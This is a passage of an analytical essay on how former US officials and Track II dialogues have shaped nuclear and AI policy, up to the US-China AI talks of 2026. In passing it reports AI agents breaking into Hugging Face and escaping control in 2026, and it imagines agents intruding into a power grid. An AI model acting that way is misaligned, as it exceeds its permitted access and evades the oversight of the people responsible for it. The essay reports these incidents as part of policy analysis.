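Condoleezza Rice has put more of her effort into organising other experts. She directs the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford University, which launched the Stanford Emerging Technology Review with the university's engineering school in 2023. Rice co-chairs the review, in which Stanford scientists and engineers explain about ten fields, including AI, synthetic biology, semiconductors and nuclear technology, to policymakers and describe what has changed and what may come next. The review largely avoids recommending policies,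 which may make it easier for both parties to use. It also makes the review's influence hard to trace, because there are few recommendations to compare with later decisions. Rice now has a more direct route to influence as an outside participant in Trump's AI task force.

### Three nuclear precedents

McGeorge Bundy advised John F. Kennedy and Lyndon Johnson until 1966 and then ran the Ford Foundation. In "To Cap the Volcano", published in Foreign Affairs in October 1969, he argued that strategists who calculated the results of nuclear exchanges had lost touch with how political leaders think. Bundy wrote that a real president or general secretary would see even one hydrogen bomb on one of his own cities as a catastrophic blunder, whereas a strategist using a model might accept the loss of ten cities in exchange for an advantage. If he was right, new weapons gave neither superpower any political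 benefit, and both could accept limits without matching each other missile for missile. Bundy had advised Kennedy during the Cuban missile crisis, so he had some firsthand knowledge of how a president thinks about nuclear war.

In 1982 Bundy joined the diplomat George Kennan, the former defense secretary Robert McNamara and the arms negotiator Gerard Smith in making a more radical proposal. NATO planned to use nuclear weapons first if it was losing a conventional war in Europe. The four men argued that nobody could expect a small nuclear exchange to stay small, so NATO was threatening to destroy the countries it was defending. They also argued that the threat was becoming harder to believe. They asked the alliance to consider pledging never to use nuclear weapons first, and to strengthen its conventional forces so that it could safely make that pledge.

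Four West Germans, including the scholar Karl Kaiser and the former defence minister Georg Leber, replied in the same journal. They feared that such a pledge would make a Soviet invasion more likely, because Moscow could invade without risking nuclear strikes on its own territory. A conventional war would also devastate West Germany. Both sides thought a nuclear war in Europe would be a disaster, but they disagreed about whether the fear of one prevented smaller wars. No American president has since adopted the pledge.

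In January 2007, Kissinger joined former secretary of state George Shultz, former secretary of defense William Perry, and Sam Nunn, a former chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee, in calling for a world free of nuclear weapons in the Wall Street Journal. They argued that deterrence was becoming more dangerous as more states, and perhaps terrorists, acquired nuclear weapons. The steps they proposed included deep cuts in nuclear arsenals, longer warning times before launch, ratification of the treaty banning nuclear tests, and better security for bomb material.

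Barack Obama endorsed the goal as a candidate that October and made it American policy in a speech in Prague in April 2009, which included several of the same steps. The following month he received the four men in the Oval Office and told reporters that the Prague vision drew in many ways on their statements. Presidents rarely give such credit in public. Obama had written sympathetically about nuclear disarmament as a student in 1983, so the article did not give him the idea, but it probably made the idea safer to adopt. Kissinger's signature on the article made the goal hard to dismiss as naive, and Obama's Republican opponent, John McCain, had endorsed it too. The practical results were smaller. The United States and Russia signed a treaty in 2010, and a series of summits addressed the security of nuclear material, but the Senate never ratified the test ban.

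### Kissinger on artificial intelligence

Henry Kissinger first learned about AI at a conference session he nearly skipped, where a speaker described a program that had taught itself the board game Go. Kissinger admitted he had no technical competence, and he then organised informal discussions with people from technology and the humanities.

In *How the Enlightenment Ends*, an essay in the Atlantic, Kissinger (2018) argued that the Enlightenment began with philosophical ideas, which a new technology, printing, then spread. With AI, he wrote, the technology came first, and nobody had a philosophy to guide it. He worried that AI might misread human instructions because it lacks context. He also worried that it might change how people think, since a program plays Go only to win, while human players also hope to learn something. His third worry was that AI might reach correct conclusions it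 could not explain, leaving societies to live by decisions they did not understand.

He also claimed that AI, unlike earlier automation, sets its own objectives. His main example, a Go program, didn't show this, since engineers had set its objective of winning and it found only the moves. His remedy, a presidential commission of "eminent thinkers", was vague. But his worry that AI might misinterpret instructions has held up fairly well, considering that he was 95 and new to the subject when he wrote the essay.

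Kissinger then turned to war, and in 2019 he doubted that arms control could work for AI at all, according to MIT Technology Review's *AI arms control may not be possible, warns Henry Kissinger*. Nuclear agreements had depended on each side knowing roughly what the other had, but with AI, he said, "the other side's ignorance is one of your best weapons". He developed this fear of uncertainty in *The Age of AI*, his 2021 book with the former Google chief Eric Schmidt and the computer scientist Daniel Huttenlocher. Noema's *The Age Of AI Scrambles Strategy* compares the danger to 1914, when governments unsure of the balance of power let a minor event start a world war.

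By October 2023 Henry Kissinger favoured trying arms control anyway. He and Graham Allison, a Harvard political scientist, had spent two years talking with technology leaders. In *The Path to AI Arms Control*, Kissinger and Allison (2023) begin by observing that Washington and Moscow found shared interests even while each sought superiority. Neither wanted nuclear weapons to be stolen or to spread to more countries, so they exchanged methods for keeping the weapons safe and later accepted limits on them. Kissinger and Allison argue that the United States and China had a short period in which to do something similar, because only those two countries could train the most advanced AI models.

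The two men then listed three reasons AI is harder to control. Companies develop it, and they give too little weight to national interests. It is digital, so inspectors cannot count it as they count missiles. It also advances too fast for negotiations that last decades. They proposed that Biden and Xi discuss the risks privately, with an advisory group of scientists from both countries to prepare later rounds. At home, a national commission would draft binding rules, including tests for extreme risks before a company releases a model. An international agency like the one that inspects nuclear plants would come later. Although the title refers to arms control, they did not propose a specific limit on either country's AI.

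They rejected a pause in AI development, arguing that no great power had ever forgone a new technology that it feared a rival might use to threaten its survival. The 1969 decision by the United States to give up biological weapons is hard to reconcile with this claim. Kissinger could have answered that the country gave them up only after developing them, and that it still had nuclear weapons. The claim would then hold, but more narrowly, because this answer implies that states will give up a dangerous technology when they have another way to protect themselves.

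The Strategist's *AI, arms control and the new cold war* makes a more practical objection. The United States had been restricting China's access to advanced chips since October 2022 to keep it from developing AI, so it could hardly expect China to help keep AI from third countries. Allison (2024) later defended the nuclear comparison in modest terms, describing nuclear weapons as the most recent case in which scientists and strategists tried to manage a technology that could kill millions.

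Kissinger died in November 2023. *Genesis*, which he wrote with Schmidt and Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft executive, appeared a year later and returned to the philosophical questions he had raised in 2018. It discusses whether people should become more like machines or machines more like people, and leans towards making machines more like people. When Schmidt discussed the book with Allison at Harvard, he spoke about medicine, education and climate as well as AI's dangers, according to Russia Matters' *AI in the Context of Great Power Competition* (2024).

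### Sullivan's eight worlds

Jake Sullivan has been more reluctant to commit to a single forecast. In the 2025 podcast he divided AI's effects into security, economic, social and existential questions, and set the last group aside as "too imponderable at the moment". He said he took existential risks seriously but felt better equipped to deal with cyberattacks and job losses. By early 2026 he was writing about AI systems that pursue goals their makers never intended.

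Sullivan wrote *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) with Tal Feldman, a Yale law student who previously built AI systems for the government. They argue that most disagreements about AI policy are really about unstated predictions. They pose three questions with two possible answers each, which gives eight possible worlds.

One question is whether progress leads to superintelligence, meaning AI that far outpaces humans and can improve itself, or levels off in systems that are brilliant at some tasks and poor at others. Another is whether rivals can easily copy a breakthrough. They might steal a model or use distillation, which means training a weaker model to imitate a stronger one. The third question is whether China is racing to build the most advanced models or concentrating on using and selling existing ones.

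| World | Superintelligence? | Catching up | China | Main policy for Washington |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Hard | Racing | Consider a new Manhattan Project; tighten export controls as far as possible; try for mutual restraint |
| 2 | Yes | Hard | Not racing | Protect the lead, slow down where safety requires it, give allies selective access |
| 3 | Yes | Easy | Racing | Race defensively; strengthen cyber and biological defences; work even with China against rogue users |
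| 4 | Yes | Easy | Not racing | Use a brief lead to build safeguards, or hold back; invest in robotics |
| 5 | No | Hard | Racing | Fund research for the long term; spread AI at home and abroad; keep export controls |
| 6 | No | Hard | Not racing | Use a comfortable lead for safety, medicine and education |
| 7 | No | Easy | Racing | Finance American systems abroad; consider releasing safe versions openly |
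| 8 | No | Easy | Not racing | Make American and allied systems the world's default |

The same policy can be wise in one world and harmful in another. Export controls protect a lead that may last in World One, but in World Seven China could copy the models anyway, and controls might hinder the sale of American systems. Restraint is also easier in some worlds than in others. Washington could slow down on its own in World Two, where it has no close rival. The danger is greatest in World One, but a deal with Beijing there would be fragile, since each side could gain enormously by cheating and could not easily check on the other.

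Sullivan and Feldman want officials to choose the world they think most likely and test each proposal against it. Officials should then ask which policies also work in other worlds, which ones they could reverse, and which would do serious damage if their guess were wrong. Intelligence agencies would watch for signs of a shift from one world to another and revise the odds of each.

Suppose, for illustration, that an official puts the chance of superintelligence at 30 per cent, of catching up being difficult at 50 per cent, and of China racing at 60 per cent. If the three were independent, World One would have a probability of 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.6, or 9 per cent. But China has more reason to race if superintelligence is close and latecomers stay behind. If the chance of China racing in those conditions is 90 per cent, the probability of World One rises to 13.5 per cent. World One would still be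 unlikely, but the stakes are high enough that it would deserve more attention than its probability alone would justify. Sullivan and Feldman say that World Two might not last long, because China would probably start racing overnight if the United States reached superintelligence.

Sullivan and Feldman's framework has a gap because they ask who gets superintelligence before they ask whether anyone can control it, which many AI researchers would ask first. They discuss loss of control within several worlds, but they would add a separate question about whether superintelligence would be beneficial or dangerous only once it seemed within reach. By then, a government might have spent years on a race it would not have entered had it asked that question earlier.

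Sullivan's recommendations are less conditional than the matrix. In *The Tech High Ground* (2026), he describes competition with China as having no endpoint, which fits the last four worlds better than the first. He wants the United States to rebuild its manufacturing, adopt new military technology faster, spread its digital systems abroad and keep relations with China stable enough to prevent disaster. He would restrict only a few technologies, above all advanced chips, but restrict them tightly. He rejects the criticism that the controls pushed China to make its own chips, saying that Beijing had already made this a top priority.

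He also thinks that a technological lead gives Washington more leverage in talks about risk, which implicitly answers the objection to Kissinger and Allison. That answer is reasonable, though Beijing may decide to catch up before it negotiates. Unlike Kissinger and Allison, he doubts that the nuclear inspection agency is a good model. He told PBS that a new international body should include companies and civil society, since AI affects far more than one class of weapon.

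### Freezing AI or staying ahead

Susan Rice, who held Sullivan's post under Obama, proposed in September 2026 that Washington and Beijing freeze AI development. *US and China are unlikely to limit the development*, an opinion column in The Indian Express, describes a trap in which companies cannot slow down because of other companies, and countries because of other countries. A joint freeze is attractive because, if everyone stopped together, no company or country would have to fall behind to be safe.

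The nearest nuclear precedent for an AI freeze is the informal halt to testing that Washington and Moscow began in late 1958. It lasted almost three years without a treaty, which shows that rivals can stop together, but it ended when the Soviet Union abruptly resumed testing. The resumption was obvious because large nuclear explosions are easy to detect, whereas training an AI model is easier to hide. An AI freeze would also preserve whatever lead the United States had at the start, so China would have a reason to refuse.

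The Center for American Progress (2026), a think tank close to the Democrats, made a milder proposal, urging both governments to use talks planned for September to share their fears about loss of control and begin discussing how to moderate the pace.

Several other former advisers think American superiority is the better protection. They argue mostly about nuclear weapons and trade, but their reasoning also applies to AI. Robert O'Brien, Trump's last adviser in his first term, argued in "The Return of Peace Through Strength" (2024) that rivals attack when they see weakness. He wanted a nuclear arsenal superior to those of China and Russia combined, real nuclear tests for the first time since 1992, and tougher export controls on any technology useful to China. McMaster, in *Battlegrounds* (2020), faulted earlier governments for assuming that trade would make China freer. He wrote that the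 Communist Party had instead taken technology from foreign companies and universities and passed it to its army. On this view, American restraint gives the party time to catch up.

Bolton objects to treaties. In *The Room Where It Happened* (2020), he defends leaving the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles because Russia was violating it and China had never joined, which left the United States as the only major power it restrained. A freeze on AI could fail in the same two ways if China cheated or countries outside the agreement kept making progress.

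Writers who never held the post have applied similar reasoning to AI. Dodge and Hochberg's *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (2026) starts from the premise that governments are investing heavily in AI because it could amplify their power. The Free Press' *How China Is Stealing America’s AI* (2026) warns that Beijing is repeating a familiar pattern of stealing designs, subsidising its own producers, shutting out foreign ones and flooding the world market.

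These advisers have some strong historical evidence, such as Soviet cheating on the Biological Weapons Convention. Sullivan, who favours talks, concedes that algorithms are harder to count than warheads. The case for superiority is weaker on loss of control, because an American lead does not restrain American AI systems, such as the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face. Supporters can reply that a large lead gives a country time to make its systems safe, which a close race does not. This is a good argument for a large lead if the leading country uses that time for safety.

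### What governments did with the advice

| Proposal | What happened afterwards | Evidence that the proposal caused it |
|---|---|---|
| Bundy, 1969: limit strategic weapons | First Soviet-American limits in 1972 | Weak; both governments had agreed to talks in 1968 |
| Bundy and others, 1982: no first use | The Soviet Union made the pledge that June; NATO never did | None |
| Kissinger and others, 2007: a world without nuclear weapons | Obama adopted the goal in 2009 | Good for the goal; Obama credited the authors |
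| Kissinger, 2018: a commission on AI | Congress created one that August, on AI and national security | Weak; a bill preceded his essay |
| Kissinger and Allison, 2023: talks between Biden and Xi | The two leaders agreed to official talks a month later | Possible, but officials prepared the agreement |
| Kissinger and Allison, 2023: an AI agency on the nuclear model | No such agency exists | None |
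| Sullivan, 2026: talks between Trump and Xi | A dialogue and a channel for AI incidents that September | Weak |
| Sullivan, 2026: keep advanced chips from China | The Trump administration allowed some sales | The advice failed |
| Susan Rice, 2026: freeze AI development | No freeze | None |
| O'Brien, 2024: resume nuclear tests | Trump announced tests in October 2025; his energy secretary said they would involve no nuclear explosions | Unclear |

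On AI, the US-China agreement of September 2026 is the closest match between a former adviser's advice and later state action. Sullivan had urged Trump to work with Xi on AI before leaving office, and in February 2026 he told PBS that the two leaders should put their teams to work on the risks that year. They did so in Washington that autumn. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and planned the next exchange for November, according to Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents*.

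Other people had more to do with it than Sullivan, however. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had proposed a dialogue and an incident channel before the summit, and the Center for American Progress described his September talks as a follow-up to a Trump-Xi meeting in May. After AI agents escaped that summer, both governments had another reason to want a way to report accidents. Sullivan may have contributed more through his work in office than through his essays, because American and Chinese officials had already met once to discuss AI risk, in Geneva in 2024, while he was national security adviser.

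The agreement also included nothing that would slow AI development in either country. Trump wrote before the summit that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", and CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that he refused to slow it down. Xi spoke of keeping AI under human control but did not publicly commit China to a limit. Sullivan's first step required only that the two countries talk, whereas Susan Rice's proposal would have required both to give something up.

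Advocates of superiority also got only part of what they wanted. Trump shared their dislike of limits, but his administration approved sales of advanced chips to China, even though O'Brien had called for tougher controls on technology for the country. O'Brien's article on nuclear testing came before Trump announced the tests, and O'Brien had worked in his White House, so the article could plausibly have influenced the decision. But Trump gave a different reason in his announcement, saying that other countries were already testing.

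## Unofficial talks between scientists, former officials and rival governments

O'Brien, Bolton and Sullivan wrote mainly for readers in Washington. Other former officials and many scientists talk to people from a rival country and then try to interest their own government in what they learned. Diplomats call talks between governments Track 1. Track 2 talks involve only private individuals, often former officials and scientists, while Track 1.5 talks include both private individuals and serving officials.

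### How Track II works

A Track II dialogue needs an institution in each country, a donor, and participants whom officials at home are willing to listen to. At a conference in Beijing in July 2019, people from the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, proposed talks on AI and national security to Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister who chaired Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy. The two institutions held the first round that October. Xiao Qian, the centre's deputy director, gave this account in the Brookings webinar *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Security Relations* (2025). The Minderoo Foundation, the Australian mining magnate Andrew Forrest's charity, supports the talks.

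The participants are mostly scholars and former officials, and the same people tend to return. Colin Kahl, who ran policy at the Pentagon under Biden, later led the American delegation. The delegations have met in third countries, and by video during the pandemic.

Governments tolerate such talks, and sometimes encourage them, because they can disown the results. R. David Edelman, an MIT researcher and former official who has taken part in the dialogue, said on the Brookings podcast *From Geneva* (2026) that Track II talks explore ideas rather than policies and leave governments with "total deniability". If an American diplomat suggested a limit on military AI, Beijing might treat it as an offer and Congress as a concession. A professor can suggest the same limit without committing anyone. The American government loses nothing if the Chinese side reacts badly, and American officials can propose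 the limit themselves if the Chinese side shows interest.

Participants then take the idea to their own governments by briefing officials they know, publishing a joint paper, or later taking government jobs themselves. Officials weigh the idea against intelligence reports and the wishes of the military, and if they like it, diplomats propose it to the other government. Edelman said that serving officials have no time for "100-hour dialogues, 50-page studies" and rely on outsiders for that work.

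Unofficial talks can fail to influence governments for several reasons. Participants may have lost their contacts after an election, or officials may ignore them. Chinese participants from party or state institutes may be well placed to report back, but an American cannot always tell whether they are giving their own views or following instructions. Bad relations between the governments also hinder the talks, and Xiao said that they had limited what the Brookings-Tsinghua talks could achieve.

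Another danger is that both sides agree on the wording of a statement but understand it differently. The two teams found early on that they had no shared definitions of basic AI terms, so they wrote a glossary and published it in August 2024. Dong Ting, a Tsinghua researcher who worked on it, said everyone agreed on the need to manage risks, but the question of which risks kept coming up. Some of the risks people listed were old cybersecurity problems that AI had made worse.

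### Pugwash and the treaty on missile defence

The best-known case for Track II comes from the Cold War. Twenty-two people, nearly all of them scientists, met in Pugwash, Nova Scotia, in July 1957 to discuss the danger of nuclear weapons. Three came from the Soviet Union, with their government's permission. The Pugwash conferences became a regular event, and Kissinger, then a Harvard professor, attended some in the 1960s.

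At the conference in Udaipur, India, in early 1964, the American scientists Jack Ruina and Murray Gell-Mann argued that defences against ballistic missiles would make both superpowers less safe. Suppose a country wants to be sure that 100 of its missiles would get through in a retaliatory strike, and its rival builds a defence that can stop half of the missiles fired at it. The country will now want 200 missiles. If the defence then fails in a war, all 200 will land, and the rival will be worse off than if it had built nothing. Missiles were also cheaper than the interceptors needed to stop them, so the rival could not expect to win by building more.

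Many of the Soviet participants found this argument strange, because protecting one's own people seemed obviously good. Alexei Kosygin, the Soviet premier, reacted the same way when Defense Secretary Robert McNamara made the argument to him at a summit in Glassboro, New Jersey, in June 1967. Scientists from both countries kept discussing it at Pugwash and in a smaller group organised by Paul Doty, Meselson's colleague at Harvard. A month after Glassboro, Andrei Sakharov wrote to the party leadership urging it to accept an American proposal for a joint halt to missile defences. The Soviet government agreed in 1968 to negotiate on defences as well as missiles. In May 1972 the two countries signed a treaty limiting each to two defensive sites, with up to 100 interceptors at each site.

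In *Unarmed Forces* (1999), the political scientist Matthew Evangelista makes the fullest case that the meetings mattered. He argues that Soviet scientists adopted the American reasoning and used it with their own leaders. He also explains why their influence varied over time. In the centralised Soviet system, few scientists could reach the top, but a leader whom they persuaded could impose the new policy. When Mikhail Gorbachev opened up Soviet politics, more experts got a hearing, but so did their opponents, who could obstruct the leader's decisions. China today is closer to the older Soviet pattern, so one Chinese scientist with access to the leadership may have more influence than many without it.

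Emanuel Adler's "The Emergence of Cooperation" (1992) begins earlier, in the United States, where American strategists and scientists worked out the theory of arms control around 1960 and persuaded their government of it. The theory then reached Moscow by several routes, including Pugwash and official American statements. Adler treats these Americans as an epistemic community in Haas's sense. His account gives Pugwash less credit, because McNamara was making the same argument to Kosygin in person.

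Sceptics reply that both governments would have sought a treaty anyway. The Soviet missile defences around Moscow were expensive and unlikely to stop a large attack. In September 1967 the United States announced that it would build its own defence, so the Soviet Union faced a race against a richer country with better electronics. Soviet leaders could have wanted a treaty for these reasons without accepting any theory about deterrence.

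This objection explains the timing better than Evangelista does, since the Soviet position changed only after the American announcement. It explains less well how the two governments came to agree on the odd principle that each should leave its own cities open to attack. By the time Soviet leaders had a reason to listen, their experts had heard the argument for years and could explain it. Most plausibly, the meetings made a treaty easier to reach once both governments had other reasons to want one.

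Private scientists could also change the facts that governments argued about. In 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to place seismic instruments near the main Soviet nuclear test site, and American seismologists were working there by July. The arrangement weakened the claim that Moscow would never accept monitoring on its own soil, but the Reagan administration continued its nuclear tests.

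### Kissinger's visit and the AI dialogues

Kissinger flew to Beijing in July 2023, aged 100, and met Defense Minister Li Shangfu, the senior diplomat Wang Yi and Xi Jinping. The State Department said he had gone as a private citizen. Li, who was under American sanctions, had recently refused talks with the American defense secretary. White House spokesman John Kirby said it was unfortunate that a private citizen could meet the minister when the government could not, and that officials looked forward to hearing what Kissinger had learned.

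Kissinger therefore had access in Beijing and a way of reporting back to Washington. Little is publicly known about how much he discussed AI with Xi. That November, Xi and Biden met at Woodside, California, and agreed to hold talks on AI. Kissinger's visit may have helped prepare Xi for those talks, but nobody has published evidence that it did. Kissinger died two weeks after the summit, and no other American had the same standing with Chinese leaders.

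The Brookings-Tsinghua talks depend less on one person. At the webinar in 2025, Chris Meserole, who helped start them at Brookings, said the founders feared an arms race between two countries that hardly spoke about AI. They had noticed that rules on nuclear weapons usually began between two rivals and then spread to other countries, so they started with the United States and China. The teams discussed how military AI picks targets, whether it complies with international law, and how to check its training data.

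Fu Ying and John Allen, a retired Marine general who was then president of Brookings, also publicly called for international norms on military AI, according to Zheng's South China Morning Post report, *China-US relations*. After Woodside, Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* promised that the two teams would support both governments in their official talks. Xiao thinks the dialogue achieved its original aims, which she described as mutual understanding and trust among the experts, but officials may not share that understanding and trust.

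The International Dialogues on AI Safety bring together more computer scientists than security experts. Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two of the best-known Western AI researchers, convened the first meeting with Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua at Ditchley Park in England in October 2023. In Beijing the following March, the participants agreed on a list of "red lines", under which no AI system should copy or improve itself without human approval, seek power, help people build weapons of mass destruction, carry out serious cyberattacks on its own, or deceive its makers. In Venice in September 2024, participants asked governments to prepare together for AI emergencies, and in Shanghai in July 2025 they issued a statement on keeping advanced AI under human control.

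Several of these scientists can reach officials. Xi wrote to Yao in June 2024 to praise his work, and Bengio chairs a scientific report on AI safety for a large group of governments. Their statements go much further than anything Washington and Beijing have agreed to, partly because private individuals can endorse a ban on power-seeking AI without having to define the term in law or enforce the ban on a company.

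### Human control over nuclear weapons

Brookings has a stronger claim to have influenced an official text. Biden and Xi met in Lima on November 16, 2024, and the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024) recorded that they affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". At the webinar two months later, Kahl said that the Track II participants had already found that they agreed on this aim, and that he was proud the two presidents had endorsed it. Forrest, the donor, went further, attributing the presidents' agreement to the publication of the glossary.

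Forrest's version is hard to believe because the glossary had been out for only three months and the idea was much older. According to Breaking Defense's *Biden launches AI risk and safety talks with China* (2023), experts said before the Woodside summit that nuclear weapons could be a key point of agreement on AI, and China was showing signs of interest. The United States had already adopted the principle for its own weapons in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, but China's reasons for accepting it still need explaining.

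In the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024), a reporter pointed out that China had recently refused to sign a text with a similar rule in Seoul, and asked how its position had changed. Sullivan, the US national security adviser, said he could not speak for Beijing. "We did not have this agreement at Woodside," he added, leaving reporters to draw their own conclusions. His answers about the agreement did not mention unofficial talks.

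| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| American and Chinese experts agreed on the principle in Track II talks | Kahl, who led the American team, says they did |
| The experts told their governments | Likely, given their former posts, but no public record shows it |
| The American government supported the principle | It was official policy by 2022 |
| Officials negotiated the sentence | Sullivan says it took more than a year |
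| Track II changed China's position | None |
| The two presidents affirmed the principle | The White House published it |

The start and end of this chain are on record, but the middle is not. The Track II talks could have helped modestly by showing Chinese officials that their own experts saw no trap in the wording, or they could have made no difference. Kahl's statement does not settle the question, because he was proud of the talks and was introducing them to an audience that included their donor.

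The sentence required little of either country, apart from China's break with Russia over it. Sullivan said there was no imminent risk that anyone would hand nuclear weapons over to AI, and presented the agreement as a simple principle to build on. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* notes that it was not a formal agreement. *China, US Launch AI Dialogue*, from the newsletter aisafetychina, reports that in May 2026 Sun Chenghao, a researcher at the Tsinghua centre, proposed extending the principle to other nuclear powers.

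### From Geneva to Shenzhen

Official talks show how ready governments were to take up these ideas. American and Chinese officials met in Geneva on May 14, 2024, for the first government dialogue on AI. Chris McGuire, who led policy on AI and China on Biden's NSC staff, writes in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* that the Americans sent technical experts to describe the greatest shared risks, while the Chinese sent diplomats who complained about export controls on chips. Singer (2026) describes the meeting similarly in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*.

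American commentators disagree about why it failed. Ryan Hass, who runs Brookings' China centre and once handled China policy in the White House, called the meeting "shambolic" and blamed poor preparation, as each side had arrived with its own agenda. Mark Beall, a former head of AI policy at the Pentagon, wrote in Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* that it had produced nothing because Washington lacked leverage. McGuire thinks Beijing never wanted a real conversation about safety. Diplomats could fix the problem Hass describes by agreeing on an agenda beforehand, but that would not help much if McGuire is right.

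The governments did not hold another AI dialogue for more than two years, which Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, found remarkable given how fast AI was advancing. The unofficial talks continued. Brookings and Tsinghua had held 11 rounds by January 2025 and 14 by June 2026, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026). Maintaining some contact during such a gap may be Track II's most dependable function.

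Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to resume government talks on AI, China's foreign ministry confirmed (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). An analysis by Fudan University in Shanghai, citing Reuters, reported that the two countries' trade negotiators were now coordinating the talks. Trade teams meet often, so they offered a stable channel. But they spend their time bargaining over tariffs and chips, and according to the analysis, the AI talks were likely to lean toward those issues. The security scholars and scientists in Track II probably have fewer contacts among trade negotiators.

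Before the September summit in Washington, the Center for American Progress proposed five results for the talks: an "AI red phone" for emergencies, a shared definition of a genuine security threat, a working group with a date for its next meeting, a joint commitment to publish safety research, and a statement by both presidents on loss of control. China's state broadcaster had also asked for real security threats to be distinguished from technological competition, so the definition looked like a promising place to start.

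The summit's incident channel and Super Intelligence Dialogue, which China calls the AI Dialogue, roughly match the red phone and the working group. There was still no definition of an incident, though both sides had reason to want one. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, wrote that it was unclear what would count as an incident or what each government would tell the other.

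The gap matters because the channel exists for confusing situations. Suppose AI agents from an American company accidentally break into a Chinese power grid. Chinese officials would see an intrusion from American servers and might take it for an attack. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the researcher Christopher LaRoche says it is unclear how either government could assure the other that such an intrusion was not deliberate. A telephone line would help only if the company promptly told Washington what had happened and Chinese officials believed the American explanation.

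In November Bessent said the two countries would go on competing in AI but had to reduce the risks together, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected them to compare methods for testing advanced models before release. Around the time of the May summit, a researcher at the Tsinghua centre had called for exchanges on testing and for a way to communicate about AI incidents. The unofficial experts had useful ideas early, but Bessent may not have got them from Track II, since American think tanks were proposing similar things and the summer's runaway agents had made the need obvious.

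Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen for about an hour on November 19 (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). Xi said that AI must always remain under human control, according to the state newspaper Global Times (2026). The next day Trump told reporters that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails", but *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers little results* (WGCU/NPR, 2026) found no details of what these would be or when anyone would negotiate them. It is also unclear whether the Super Intelligence Dialogue held its own session that month.

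Bessent then told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions. Read literally, this goes far beyond the 2024 sentence, which covers only nuclear weapons. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how it would work. They would have to decide which military operations it covers, and whether an officer who approves a machine's list of targets in a few seconds counts as taking part.

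The two governments had planned to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to *China and the US agree* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News.

### Do the talks help China catch up?

McGuire argues against broad talks because he thinks Chinese leaders worry more about trailing the United States in AI than about terrorists with AI models, and therefore treat safety talks as a way to get American technology. He estimates that China is about eight months behind. He adds that Chinese military strategists describe arms control as a "struggle" in which great powers protect their advantages, and believe that Soviet concessions to Washington contributed to the Soviet decline.

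Beall heard something similar in his own unofficial meetings in Beijing in 2026. When he mentioned how long the United States and the Soviet Union had taken to coordinate on nuclear weapons after the Cuban Missile Crisis, a Chinese counterpart replied, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union." The people he met complained about export controls, then limits on renting computing power abroad, then blacklists of Chinese firms, and only then asked to talk about managing risk. After the trip, Beall still favoured narrow cooperation on weaponised and runaway AI, combined with tighter export controls.

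McGuire also wants a narrow dialogue, but he does not expect an effective agreement until the United States is further ahead. He thinks stricter controls could extend the American lead to 18 or 24 months, and that China would then fear American AI enough to accept limits on both countries. He thinks China would comply because it would expect Washington to catch it cheating.

The nuclear record partly supports him. Moscow signed the first agreements on a hotline and nuclear testing in 1963, when the United States was far ahead in missiles. But Moscow did not accept limits on its own missiles until 1972, after it had roughly caught up. A country that is far behind has little reason to sign a deal that keeps it there, and the Chinese strategists McGuire cites already suspect that arms control does this.

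Defenders of the talks mostly accept that Beijing wants chips and technology, and argue that Washington can talk without supplying either. Singer would reject any trade of chips for safety promises. He would let the two sides compare how they organise tests, but not share the methods they use to make models reveal sensitive data. IAPS's *Topics for Track IIs* recommends that Track II talks cover safety research that does little to make AI more capable, such as ways to detect when a system is behaving oddly. Deciding what is safe to share may be harder in practice, since engineers who understand how to control a model often understand how to improve it.

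Singer also thinks China has changed since Geneva. The Shanghai AI Lab now tests models for extreme risks, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said its results were similar to his company's. The Center for American Progress points to a selfish motive that may better convince sceptics. An AI system that caused chaos across China could threaten the Communist Party's rule, and the party probably fears a reckless American company more than its own laboratories.

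Beijing could also use friendly talks to delay new export controls. An economist quoted in NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* said Xi's officials needed to negotiate "night and day" before the Miami summit to stop further restrictions. So far the talks have not prevented new restrictions. The Commerce Department restricted remote access to advanced chips on November 16, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. Xi still called for closer cooperation on AI safety.

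Another problem with waiting for a bigger lead, Zilan Qian argues in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, is that Americans may go on feeling threatened however large it becomes, because their fear of China rests only partly on measured capabilities. On a visit to Washington, she asked people who wanted a bigger lead, "How far ahead is far ahead?", and nobody had a clear answer. McGuire gives a figure for the lead he thinks possible, but does not say how large it would have to be before Washington should start to bargain.

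## Published warnings that governments took up: nuclear winter and mirror life

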